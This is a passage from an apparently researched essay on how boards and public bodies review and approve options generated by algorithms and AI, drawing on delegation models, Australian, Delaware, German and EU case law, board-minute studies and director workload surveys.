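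Park tested this with 20 business scenarios, each with two options. A version of Meta's Llama model with such training was much less able than one without it to change its recommendation when circumstances changed. In separate ranking tasks, the training also changed which stakeholders the model favoured. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were at least as rigid, though Park could not compare them with untrained versions. A manager might therefore tell the board in good faith that the model had considered everything relevant.

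The argument that inspection discourages initiative is weaker for software. A program won't search less thoroughly because a board might overrule it, although the analysts who set it up might take less care. The more likely problem is that people put in less effort because they have the software. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted Aghion and Tirole's formula to study this in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In one version, a human has the final say but accepts the AI's recommendation if their own search fails. The human searches less when the AI is better.

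In an example using Athey and colleagues' simplest formula, the human's own choice is worth 0.8*B* to the organisation on average, and the AI's choice gives the human 80% of the personal benefit of their own favourite. Without an AI, the human's search always succeeds and the organisation gets 0.8*B*. With an AI that finds the best project 40% of the time, the human's search succeeds 68% of the time and the organisation gets about 0.67*B*. With an AI that finds it 90% of the time, the human's search succeeds 28% of the time, but the organisation gets 0.87*B*. A mediocre option generator could therefore be worse than none, while an excellent one could be worth having even if board members rarely looked for alternatives to its options. Athey and colleagues had employees such as hiring managers in mind, and they assumed that an AI that learns what the projects are worth will pick the best one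 for the organisation. They acknowledged that giving an AI the correct objective is difficult.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) added the effort of checking in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker can do a task alone, give it to an AI without checking the result, or give it to the AI and check. In their main illustration, the worker alone succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If the worker checks the AI's work, catches more than about 38% of its errors and redoes those tasks, the success rate rises above 75%. A worker who is bad at catching errors may decide that checking isn't worth the effort but still use the AI to save work, which makes the worker better off but hurts the institution because the success rate drops to 65%.

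This result does not depend on automation bias, because the worker has correctly weighed the effort of checking against its benefits. Huang and colleagues also found that a small difference in the ability to check can cause a sudden change in behaviour. Board members might face similar incentives, since they spend hours reading while most of the benefit goes to shareholders or the public. But the model covers one worker on one task, whereas a board can divide the checking among its members or pay someone else to do it.

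### What the models leave out

In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) himself wrote that the agenda-setter model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". He noted that to predict an outcome, a researcher must specify what the setter and the voters want and know, what the rules are and whether voters look ahead. The $80 million result depends on these details. If the school board disliked each dollar of overspending twice as much as a dollar of underspending, it would accept at most $65 million. Romer and Rosenthal's model also has one vote and no amendments, whereas a real board can usually amend a proposal, ask for another or replace the chief executive. Romer and Rosenthal (1979) allowed for uncertain turnout and repeated votes in a follow-up, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*.

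None of these models includes deliberation. The school board wants to spend $50 million whatever anyone says at the meeting. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, evidence can change the approver's mind, but only the proposer can produce it. Aghion and Tirole's board can learn what each project is worth, but the list of projects is fixed, so no member can suggest a new one. The models may therefore understate the value of a discussion in which members discover what they want or think of a new option.

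The models also can't be used to measure how much real authority a particular board has. The values of *E*, *e* and *a* used here are illustrations, and nobody can work out a board's actual values from its minutes. Aghion and Tirole suggested counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but warned that subordinates may not propose projects they expect to be rejected. A board that never rejects anything may therefore have no real authority, or it may have so much that managers propose only what they know it wants.

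## What the law requires before an approval counts as a decision

A board's vote can bind a company even if no director has read the papers. The law deals with careless approval mainly through the duties each director owes the company, and courts usually apply those duties years later, after something has gone wrong. Judges therefore rule on whether particular directors took enough care, and seldom on whether the board deliberated. A director can meet the standard of care without knowing which options an algorithm removed.

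### The Star casino case

*ASIC v Bekier* (2026) was the first Australian judgment to discuss directors' use of AI, according to *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 lecture by Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales. The case was about money laundering risks at Star Entertainment Group, a listed casino operator. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the companies regulator, sued 11 current and former directors and officers in December 2022, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Star Decision*. Two executives admitted breaches before the trial. The remaining defendants were the chief executive, Matthias Bekier; the chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin; and seven non-executive directors, who sat on the board but did not run the business.

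Suncity was Star's largest "junket", a business that brings gamblers to a casino, and had its own gaming room. ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026) put Star's turnover from Suncity at about A$5.9 billion in the 2019 financial year. Justice Michael Lee found that Bekier had not dealt properly with the accounting firm KPMG's report on weaknesses in Star's controls, or with the risks of Suncity's room. Bekier also failed to properly inform the board that customers had been using China UnionPay cards to fund gambling, which the card company prohibited. Martin took part in misleading Star's bank about the cards, did not tell the board, and failed to advise it properly about Suncity. ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026) reports that the court later banned Bekier from managing corporations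 for six years and Martin for seven.

Lee dismissed the claims against the seven non-executives, and ASIC did not appeal. Section 180(1) of Australia's Corporations Act requires the care and diligence that a reasonable person would exercise in the same office and in the company's circumstances. In passages that Bell quoted, Lee said that directors may rely on what managers tell them, without verifying it, unless they know or ought to know facts that make relying on it unsafe. They must inquire if they are suspicious or if a prudent director would be. They also can't rely on management's advice instead of examining an important matter that belongs to the board.

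If a reasonable person would have taken a step only with extra information, and a director did not have that information, the director's failure to take that step is irrelevant, according to the catchwords at the head of the judgment, which Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment) [2026] FCA 196* reproduces. The non-executives still only narrowly avoided liability, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, which says the court sharply criticised them for insufficient scrutiny.

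Directors usually have no information about the options an algorithm excluded. On Lee's reasoning, they are unlikely to be liable for failing to question an exclusion that nobody reported, unless something in the pack should have made them suspicious. Suppose the board choosing a clinic site from a scored list of forty were a company board. If the list omitted a disused hospital that everyone in town expected to see, the directors would have a reason to inquire. They would find it much harder to notice that the scores ignored rush-hour travel. But a court might allow this board to rely less on its staff than Star's non-executives did, because choosing the site is the board's own job, whereas Star's non-executives were overseeing managers' work. This question did not arise in *Bekier*.

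Excusing directors for what they did not know might reward them for not asking, but Lee limited this with what he called an irreducible requirement that directors take reasonable steps to put themselves in a position to guide and monitor management. A director who never asks how staff produced the options might not meet it. Lee did not specify in the judgment how many questions about a model would be enough.

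### Oversized board packs and AI summaries

Lee used the case to complain that board packs had grown from modest bundles into "an electronic publishing project", with summaries on top of longer summaries, then detailed papers, then appendices. Each part is sensible by itself, but together they are oppressive. *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, relays his account that directors cope by reading what looks central, scanning what seems material and assuming that somebody would have highlighted anything alarming.

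According to the catchwords, directors can't use an inability to cope with the volume of papers as an excuse, because a board controls the information it receives. A board that gets an unreadable pack can therefore ask for a shorter one, but the shorter pack may not explain the options any better. Staff could cut a 400-page pack to 40 pages by removing the appendix that defines the scores, which would make it harder for the board to question those scores.

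Lee accepted that many directors already use AI informally to prepare for meetings, although few boards have formally endorsed it. He advised boards to discuss any use openly and adopt a policy on it, with a central role for chairs and company secretaries. He saw "considerable potential" in the technology, according to Mondaq's *Star decision key learnings for the employment and safety context*, but warned against using AI summaries in place of careful reading. Few large companies seem to have published such a policy for their boards. In April 2026, Bell's researchers found no mention of generative AI in the public board charters of 21 of Australia's largest listed companies. Many of these companies say they have internal AI policies, but outsiders can't read them.

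Law firms disagree about how far the judge went. Maddocks reports that directors must receive papers they can properly digest without AI. On that reading, a pack too large to digest is defective, and the board should demand a better one. Holding Redlich suggests that directors may have to use AI if they can't otherwise get through the material before a meeting, so a director given the same pack might be expected to summarise it with software.

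None of the breaches that ASIC listed involved AI, and Lee could have decided every claim without his remarks about it. Lawyers call such remarks "obiter dicta", and later courts can adopt them but don't have to. Lee was also discussing software that helps people read papers, and he did not consider software that chooses the options those papers describe.

### Information and judgment

Lee developed the distinction between processing information and exercising judgment in a speech that August, *All the Right Notes* (2026). He pointed out that people created the enormous board packs before AI arrived. He wants machines to take over work that requires no judgment, so that people have more time for work that does, but he thinks people should not delegate decisions whose legitimacy depends on human judgment. He rejected a suggestion by Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior English judge, that fully automated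 court rulings might be acceptable if both parties consent, because in his view some parts of judging must remain human even if the parties would give them up.

His argument applies to choosing a model's objective. He said a machine may show with great sophistication how to achieve an objective, but that this can't establish why anyone should prefer it. A water company's model can find the cheapest way to meet demand, but the company's directors still have to decide whether they prefer that plan to one that takes less water from rivers.

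The distinction is harder to apply to the rest of the model because apparently technical steps can contain value judgments, as Laufer and colleagues found. A board that gives software everything that seems to require no judgment could hand over many small choices, such as the limit on children's extra travel, without noticing.

Lee recognized how much assumptions matter in expert evidence. Shareholders who sue a company often hire an economist to run an "event study", a statistical estimate of how far news moved the share price. The company hires another economist, who commonly reaches the opposite conclusion. The results depend on which market index and dates the economist chooses and how they treat other news, and Lee observed that the dispute usually comes back to the factual assumptions. He suggested that a court could settle those assumptions first and then have an AI system assemble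 the specialist knowledge. Both sides could still point out errors and call their own experts.

A board could follow a similar order by agreeing on the demand forecast and the travel limits before anyone runs the model. But unlike a court, most boards have no opposing party with a strong reason to attack the other side's assumptions.

Lee also proposed a court-run AI tool to organise the arguments of people who have no lawyer. It would have to keep their original material available, let them correct its summary, and not silently drop an argument because it looked weak. Lee was writing about litigants, but the last safeguard also addresses the problem of software excluding options from a board pack. It would require the software to report a weak option as rejected and leave it where members could find it.

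### Whether the Australian protections cover AI

Australian directors have several statutory protections if a decision turns out badly. Bell examined three of them in his May 2026 lecture. His doubts are a useful guide to where an AI-assisted approval could be vulnerable, although they are not rulings. He said he would mostly raise questions that might later come before him as a judge.

Section 198D of the Corporations Act lets directors delegate their powers to a committee, a fellow director, an employee or "any other person". A computer program is not a person under the Act, so Bell concluded that directors have no power to delegate to AI. But they can delegate to a manager who uses AI. Section 190 makes them responsible for what the manager does unless they meet two conditions. They must have believed, in good faith, on reasonable grounds and after any inquiry the circumstances called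 for, that the manager was reliable and competent. They must also have had reasonable grounds to believe that the manager would comply with directors' duties.

Bell asked what competence means when a planning manager may know a lot about schools but very little about the model that ranks them. It is unclear whether directors need grounds to trust the manager's knowledge of schools, the manager's use of the model or both. If the manager only passes on what the software produced, a court might treat this as a delegation to the software, which section 190 does not cover.

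The protection for reliance matters more to most boards, because members usually keep the final vote and rely on staff for information. Under section 189, a court presumes that a director's reliance on information or advice was reasonable if it came from an employee, a professional adviser or expert, another director or a committee. The director must also have relied on it in good faith and after making an "independent assessment" of it, taking account of what the director knows about the company and how complex the company is.

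If an analyst at a water company runs an investment model and writes a report on the results, section 189 could apply because an employee prepared the information. Bell thought, however, that the director might also have to believe that the analyst is competent to use AI responsibly. A director who asks a chatbot about the same investments at home is in a weaker position, because no employee or expert prepared the answer.

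Bell found the requirement of independent assessment hardest to reconcile with AI. He asked how a director could assess advice when nobody knows, or perhaps can know, the data or reasoning behind it. This objection applies most strongly to a language model, whose stated reasons may differ from what actually caused its recommendation. The water company's analyst can write down the investment model's objective and constraints, and a director can assess those without following the calculation. Bell did not draw this distinction, but he said the inquiry would depend on the type and quality of the AI and the nature of the decision.

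The business judgment rule, in section 180(2), protects a director who makes a judgment in good faith for a proper purpose and has no material personal interest in it. The director must also be informed to the extent they reasonably believe appropriate, and rationally believe that the judgment is in the company's best interests. Bell thought it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts an AI system's recommendation could use this protection. He cited *ASIC v Rich*, in which the judge required a conscious decision and would not protect a director who had never considered the matter. He also cited *United Petroleum v Herbert Smith Freehills*, in which the judge said a belief is rational if some arguable reasoning supports it, even if the reasoning is unconvincing.

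That second test is easy to pass. A director who thinks "this site scored highest on cost and access, and those are what we care about" has an arguable reason, even without knowing how access was measured or which sites were dropped. Bell's warning therefore applies to directors who do no thinking of their own, and probably not to those who think briefly about a misleading summary. A director who doesn't qualify for one of these protections is in breach only if a court also finds that they took less care than a reasonable person would have.

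But directors may also face pressure to use AI. Bell quoted Patrick O'Malley, a law professor, who argues that courts will expect boards to be better informed as AI makes more information available, and will ask whether they used all the tools that could have helped. Bell thought it too demanding to make boards consult all available digital information. In his view, a board should ask whether it has enough reliable information to decide. But where a decision depends on large volumes of data, he suggested that directors might benefit from using AI to check a view they have formed themselves. Forming a view first would also help directors review options, since a director who has already thought of a compromise plan can ask why the model's list doesn't contain one.

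Bell also worried that directors would defer to AI as a group. His example was Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm that announced in 2014 that it had appointed an algorithm called VITAL to its board. VITAL had observer status and no vote, but the managing director said the board had agreed to make no positive investment decision without its corroboration. Bell thought such a veto hard to reconcile with collective decision-making. In modelling terms, the board had made VITAL's approval a constraint, so directors could still debate the investments that passed but could not make one that failed.

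He recommended that managers tell the board whether they used AI in preparing reports and recommendations, how they used it, what they checked and whether they consider the result reliable. That would have exposed the AI use in Alaska's cellphone draft. But it might not reveal that options had been excluded, because a manager could honestly disclose the software, confirm that every figure was correct and never mention the options the software had removed.

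### Uninformed approval in Delaware and Germany

Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, where *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) is a well-known precedent on approving a proposal too quickly. The board of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, agreed to sell the company for $55 a share after a meeting of about two hours, in which the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, spoke for about 20 minutes. The directors had no valuation of the company and had not seen the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that they had been grossly negligent in failing to inform themselves, even though the price was well above the market price and several of them were experienced chief executives.

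The $55 figure came from staff calculations of whether buyers could borrow enough to pay such a price and repay the loans from the company's cash flow. The calculations were sound for that purpose, but the result was used as an estimate of the company's worth, and nobody on the board found out. A school board can make the same mistake when a model minimises average travel and the board reads the result as the fairest plan. The court did not require the directors to value the company themselves, but they needed to ask where the number came from.

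Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on outside experts, if the company selected them with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe that the subject is within the experts' competence. Trans Union's directors tried to use this protection and failed, partly because Van Gorkom's talk was not an informed report on the price. The section is written for information that a person presents, much like Australia's law, so directors are safest when a named officer or expert vouches for a model's output.

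Directors have less to fear from *Van Gorkom* than it might appear. In 1986 Delaware began letting shareholders approve a clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies adopted one. The court also required gross negligence, which is a much more serious failure than not noticing that a weighted score can never select a balanced plan.

Bell described a more recent Delaware case, *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, that shows how a court might reconstruct an AI-assisted decision. A South Korean games publisher had bought a studio and promised a further $250 million if sales were good enough. The chief executive wanted to avoid the payment. Company lawyers warned him of the risks, so he turned to ChatGPT and followed most of its recommendations, which led the company to break the contract. He deleted the chat logs, but the outputs still became evidence at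 trial. Although the case was about a contract rather than directors' duties, it suggests that a court could one day use prompts and answers to learn what a director asked before a vote, which minutes often omit.

In the *ISION* case of 2011, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that managers who rely on legal advice must give a qualified, independent adviser all the facts and then check carefully whether the advice is plausible. The court explained in 2015 that managers must consider whether the adviser had the necessary information, used it, and gave consistent answers to the questions a layperson would ask. They do not have to redo the legal analysis. Katja Langenbucher discusses the problem of extending such rules to machine output in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*.

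A part-time member could apply this test to a school closure model by asking which pupil numbers went into it, whether it counted the cost of extra buses, and why it offers no plan between the cheapest and the most accessible. The German cases are about advice from people. A language model complicates the test because its answers can be fluent and consistent even if it used the facts incorrectly.

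### When courts should defer

Courts in many countries avoid second-guessing business decisions that turn out badly, because directors have to take risks with incomplete information. In *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, Montagnani and Passador (2026) examine whether that restraint still makes sense when boards rely heavily on algorithms. They argue that courts defer to boards on the assumption that even bad decisions are mainly the directors' own, and that this assumption fails when directors adopt the output of a system they neither understand nor question. They would therefore keep deference only where algorithms inform human judgment rather than replace it, because courts would otherwise protect directors who had abdicated their responsibility to decide.

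Montagnani and Passador compare AI systems with financial advisers who have conflicts of interest. In the *Del Monte* case of 2011, a Delaware court criticised directors for relying on such advisers without questioning them enough. Montagnani and Passador think courts are increasingly likely to expect directors to ask similar questions about AI, especially when the supplier's commercial interests differ from the company's. They also apply the duty of loyalty to a model's objective. British directors must consider a company's long-term success and its effects on other people, so a system that optimises only shareholder returns and filters out environmental and social data could lead them to neglect that duty. Montagnani and Passador come close to treating a hidden exclusion as a legal problem, but they cite no case in which a court has done so.

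Courts have never required directors to redo the analysis behind a decision. Directors approve accounts they did not prepare and buildings they could not design. Montagnani and Passador accept this, and object only when directors hand over the judgment itself. But they base much of their case on the opacity of algorithms, and human experts are opaque too. An analyst can list every constraint in an optimisation model, which is more than a director can do with a banker's thoughts. The case for treating algorithms differently from human experts is stronger for language models, and for systems that keep changing as new data arrives, than for a fixed model with a published objective.

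It is also hard to say when a model stops informing the board's judgment and starts replacing it. If a model reduces 220 closure plans to two and the board argues for three hours before choosing one, the members have exercised judgment, but only between those two plans. A court that looked only at the meeting would probably find that people had made the decision, while one that looked at the whole process might conclude that the software and its analysts had made most of the choice.

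Montagnani and Passador warn that attempts to prove good oversight can produce paperwork without any real deliberation. They borrow the phrase "rituals of verification" from Michael Power, a scholar of auditing, to describe checklists and audit trails that satisfy a regulator while the system remains obscure. They want boards to keep traceable records of deliberation, have procedures for strange outputs and document any dissent from an algorithm's recommendation. These proposals carry the same risk, because a company secretary could fill in the records after every meeting even if no one had asked a difficult question. A note of a specific challenge and the answer to it would be better evidence of oversight than a statement that the board had considered the model.

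### Public bodies and the rejected alternatives

Courts review the decisions of school committees and most regulators under public law rather than company law. In England, public law sometimes requires a body to reveal options it has rejected. Haringey, a London council, lost some of its government funding and in 2012 consulted residents on cutting council tax relief for poorer households. The consultation papers implied that this was the only way to cover the shortfall, and did not discuss raising council tax, using reserves or reducing services. In *R (Moseley) v Haringey* (2014), the UK Supreme Court held that the consultation was unfair because residents needed to know about the alternatives and why the council had rejected them.

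The ruling protects the people a body consults, not the members who vote, and it doesn't require every consultation to list every possibility. But a school board in England that published a model's two closure plans as if no others existed could face a similar challenge. To prepare for one, staff would have to find out what the model had rejected, and board members could then read the explanation along with the public.

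### When a score is already a decision

By contrast, European data protection law can treat a score as a decision before anyone has formally approved anything. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. In one case, a lender refused a person's loan application after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score for them. When the person asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency explained the general method but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

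The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender made a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the lender, which probably didn't have one, but not from SCHUFA, which did.

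Members of a governing body can likewise have to answer for a decision that only their analysts can explain. If a court asked how strongly a board draws on a model's ranking, a board that had approved the top-ranked site at every meeting for ten years might appear to have left the decision to the model. But that conclusion could be unfair, because an analyst who has learned the board's goals may produce rankings that the board has good reason to approve.

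The ruling covers decisions about individuals that rest on their personal data. A vote to close a school or build a reservoir affects thousands of people, but it doesn't usually involve scoring any of them. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that a board's vote is void when the board follows an algorithm.

### What bank and insurance supervisors expect

Financial regulators have gone furthest in requiring boards to understand models, because a bank that underestimates its losses can fail. Large banks may use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they need against bad loans. Article 189 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires the management body, or a committee it designates, to approve all material aspects of the rating and estimation processes. Those who approve them must understand the rating systems in general terms and the management reports about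 them in detail.

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority set more specific expectations for British banks with such models in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The regulator expects boards to challenge the outputs of the most important models and to understand what those models can and can't do, when they should work acceptably and the likely effects if they perform badly. A board that met this standard would know many of the assumptions that could change a model's answer. The expectations focus less on which courses of action a model removed, because a capital model estimates a quantity and usually doesn't choose between plans.

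Insurers face comparable rules under Solvency II, the EU's insurance regime. An insurer's board or equivalent body must approve any application to use the firm's own capital model, and is responsible for keeping the model's design and operation appropriate. The insurer must also show that it uses the model widely in running the business. This "use test" is meant to stop firms from building a model for the regulator and ignoring it themselves. The test may also help directors learn how the model behaves, because they see its results repeatedly and can compare them with events, whereas a school committee that closes schools once a decade doesn't get that practice.

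Rules of this kind do not ensure that boards understand. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority said in an April 2026 letter to industry, quoted by Bell, that many boards were still developing the technical literacy they needed to challenge management on AI risks. The authority supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, whose boards are likely to have more financial expertise and better-paid advisers than those of most charities or school districts. But it was describing how boards oversee AI across the whole business, and did not assess whether directors could examine a particular set of options.

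### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, ignore or override that output, and stop the system. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias. These abilities would equip a person to reject a system's proposal, but none of these requirements specifically obliges the system to show the options it left out.

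These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Many option generators will probably remain outside Article 14 even then. The listed uses include deciding which pupils a school admits, but a model that proposes school closures ranks buildings rather than pupils, and one that compares reservoirs is a planning tool. Montagnani and Passador emphasise that the Act doesn't directly regulate company boards, though they expect its standards of oversight and record-keeping to influence how courts judge directors. If they are right, a director may have to explain to a court why the board examined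 a billion-pound plan less closely than the law requires a company to be able to examine its software for sorting job applications.

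## What minutes, surveys and workload data show about boards

Researchers seldom see how a board examines a proposal, because meetings are private and minutes often record little beyond the decisions. One study of unusually detailed minutes shows how boards handled proposals before language models existed. Later surveys estimate how many hours directors work and how many of them use AI. None of these sources covers a board reviewing options from software, so they mainly show the habits and time limits that would constrain such a review.

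### Eleven Israeli boards

In *What do boards really do?* (2013), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied the board minutes of eleven Israeli companies. The state owned nine of them outright and about half of the other two, according to the longer working paper (*What do Boards Really Do?*, 2011). The minutes covered one year per company, between 2007 and 2009, and recorded what each person said. They filled 4,758 pages and came from 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings.

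Schwartz-Ziv divided the minutes into 2,459 items, about six per meeting. Of these, 1,422 were decisions and 1,037 were updates, although one passage of the working paper swaps the two figures. For each decision, she noted whether the board had at least two alternatives and whether it voted as the chief executive wished. For every item, she noted whether the board asked for more information and whether it took an initiative, such as amending a proposal slightly or working out a new policy. She did all the coding herself and reviewed it at least twice, so her standards were probably consistent, but nobody else coded the minutes independently.

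The boards had only one option in 99% of cases. This was so even though Schwartz-Ziv counted a choice between two options when management had made its preference clear. In at least six of the eleven companies, the board did not get a second option for any decision in the whole year. Boards disagreed with the chief executive, wholly or partly, 2.5% of the time. They asked for more information on 8% of issues and took an initiative on 8.1%. (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's own early summary put disagreement with the chief executive at 3.3%, which is the working paper's figure for votes that were not unanimous.)

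These percentages make the boards look more passive than they were over a whole meeting. In 63% of meetings, the board asked for information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's wishes at least once. Boards asked for more information on 26% of audit items but only 14% of business projects. They departed from the chief executive's proposal in 4.5% of decisions on finance and on personnel, but in only 1% of decisions on business issues. Most plans from an optimisation model would probably count as business issues.

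Boards therefore received single options long before AI wrote board papers. A board that gets one recommended plan from an AI model is in much the same position as the Israeli boards were with their chief executives. Unlike the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model, the Israeli boards could also amend proposals and ask for more information, but they seldom did either.

Some directors explicitly asked for alternatives, and they usually also wanted management to say which one it preferred. In a rare case where a board did have to choose, people inside and outside the company disagreed about the assumptions behind its financial reports, and the choice greatly affected the results. The directors refused to pick between the two sets of assumptions and told the parties to agree on one. They took a position only after months of dispute. Giving a board several options may therefore not lead it to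 deliberate, especially if members think experts should choose between assumptions.

Two decisions about early retirement show how much boards' scrutiny can vary. At one large company, a director asked about the cost of replacing the retiring staff. The chief executive gave a single figure for the cost of the plan, without explaining the assumptions behind it or which costs it left out, and the board approved the plan almost immediately. At another, the chief executive gave a detailed breakdown of direct and indirect costs. The board still wanted to know who would qualify and which professions the company would hire from, so it sent the proposal back and approved it at the next meeting.

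### What votes and minutes leave out

A vote can hide an earlier argument. Two of the boards thought that the annual budget needed large cuts. One made its chief executive prepare a new budget. The other board's chief executive replied that its intervention came close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved his original budget. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's coding of votes would count this second case as agreement. In many other cases, directors who had lost the argument voted with the majority.

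Other objections are never recorded in the minutes. A director might persuade the chief executive by phone to drop a plan, and the board would then see only its replacement. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach believed that most board activity took place in meetings, but they acknowledged that they could not observe conversations elsewhere. They also could not always tell whether directors received the information they had asked for. The low rate of disagreement is therefore weak evidence of how much power these boards had, which is consistent with Aghion and Tirole's warning about counting rejections.

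A board may also have no vote on the choice that matters most. When one company lost a major strategic partner, its chief executive negotiated with several possible replacements, chose one and reported the choice to the board as an update. The board's only vote was to approve the legal papers two meetings later. If software had ranked the possible partners, a study of board votes would not have shown its effect on the choice.

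Government ministers appointed these directors, who earned between $185 and $350 per meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach think directors with more money at stake would be more active. They still expect similar behaviour on other boards, because interview studies of large American companies also found that directors avoided confrontation. The minutes came only from companies, so they are weaker evidence about school committees, whose members may answer to voters and have to meet in public.

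### Hours and pages

Serving as a director takes more time than it used to, but it is still part-time work. Sikora (2025), in *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom*, an article for the US National Association of Corporate Directors, reports that independent directors' annual commitment rose from less than 250 hours to more than 300 over a decade. The average board in a large group of listed US companies has had about ten members since 2017, so companies have not spread the extra work across more directors.

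Surveys by two executive search firms give similar figures, all based on respondents' own estimates. A survey by Spencer Stuart (2024) found an average of 242 hours a year for directors of public companies and 148 for those of private ones. Another Spencer Stuart survey, which is undated, put the averages at 321 and 150 hours, including travel, but only 95 directors supplied those hours. In Egon Zehnder's *Time Commitment*, most respondents estimated 20 to 40 days a year for one directorship, or 160 to 320 hours at eight hours a day.

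The length of board packs is less certain. Board Intelligence, which sells software for preparing and reading board papers, puts the average pack at 220 pages, up 27% since 2019. It does not say how it calculated this figure, and it has a commercial reason to draw attention to long packs. There seems to be no independent measurement, although Justice Lee's complaint about oversized packs suggests the problem is real.

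At two minutes a page, a 220-page pack takes 7 hours and 20 minutes to read. A director whose board meets eight times a year would need about 59 hours to read every pack once. That is roughly a quarter of the 242 hours a year that Spencer Stuart found for public-company directors, and 40% of the 148 hours for private-company directors. Directors could therefore read everything, but the same hours also have to cover meetings and any committee work. In Spencer Stuart's undated survey, 43% of public-company directors spent at least six hours a month on audit committee work, or at least 72 hours a year.

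Annual totals also don't show how soon members must read each pack. If a pack arrives five days before the meeting, a member with a full-time job has to find more than seven hours to read it before then. Two minutes may be enough for a page of narrative, but a member needs longer with a page of weights or site scores to work out what would change the ranking.

### The capacity condition

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the problem as a simple condition. A body can properly review what it approves only if

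*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

*V* is the number of items that need review in a given period, *L* is the time a reviewer needs to examine one item at the required depth, and *C* is the time available. If *V* × *L* is greater than *C*, reviewers must either skip some items or examine each one less thoroughly, and they will miss more errors either way. Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis, and nobody has measured *L* for a board paper.

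A city transport board might receive a 220-page pack containing four proposals from optimisation models: a depot closure, a new bus network, a maintenance plan and a set of fares. Each proposal is 30 pages long and takes an hour to read. A member then needs another two hours to find the important assumptions, question an analyst and learn which options the model dropped. *V* is 4 and *L* is 3 hours, so a member needs 12 hours for all four proposals.

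Each member can spare 12 hours before the meeting. The other 100 pages of the pack take 3 hours and 20 minutes, which leaves 8 hours and 40 minutes for the proposals, or 72% of the time they need. The board has several ways to close the gap:

| Arrangement | Time needed per member | Time available per member |
|---|---|---|
| Every member examines all four proposals | 12 hours | 8 hours 40 minutes |
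| The board postpones two proposals | 6 hours | 8 hours 40 minutes |
| Staff list the assumptions and dropped options, which saves an hour per proposal | 8 hours | 8 hours 40 minutes |
| Everyone reads all four papers, but each member investigates only one proposal | 6 hours | 8 hours 40 minutes |

If members divide the reading, they have to use the meeting to tell each other what they found. Suppose a three-hour meeting covers four proposals and spends 1 hour and 40 minutes on other business. That leaves 80 minutes, or 20 minutes per proposal. If members need 40 minutes to question staff and argue about each one, the four would take 160 minutes. Dividing the reading can't make up the difference, because everyone has to be present for the discussion. A committee could hold some of the debate earlier, but only its own members would hear it.

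Presenting real alternatives would make *L* larger, because a paper that compares three depot plans takes longer to read and debate than one that recommends a single plan. This may be one reason the Israeli boards almost always got a single option. A board that asks for more choice may also have to accept fewer items on its agenda.

Naito also explains why written output from AI can be slow to review. A reader must first decide whether each sentence states a fact, an inference or an opinion, because each needs a different check. In the transport board's pack, "closing the depot will save $4 million" could be an accountant's calculation, a model's estimate or a sentence that a language model added because it sounded plausible.

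Naito's main warning is about fields such as patents and court filings, where anyone can submit material and AI lets submissions grow faster than the number of reviewers. A board is less exposed to this problem because it can usually limit its own agenda. But staff who can produce a modelled proposal in a day may send the board more proposals, and some decisions have legal deadlines. Having enough time also doesn't guarantee a good review, because reading a board pack more carefully won't reveal an option that it omits.

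### What less time did to patent examiners

The best evidence of what happens when reviewers lose time comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) found that examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them after promotions that cut their time per application. The extra patents were of below-average quality.

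In a 2014 working paper, Frakes and Wasserman followed the same patent examiners through their promotions, using data on 1.4 million applications that the office disposed of between 2002 and 2012. An examiner spends 19 hours on an application on average, including correspondence with the applicant. Each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the allotted time by about 10% to 15%. For applications on artificial intelligence, the allotted time falls from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade in the study to 23.4 hours at the highest.

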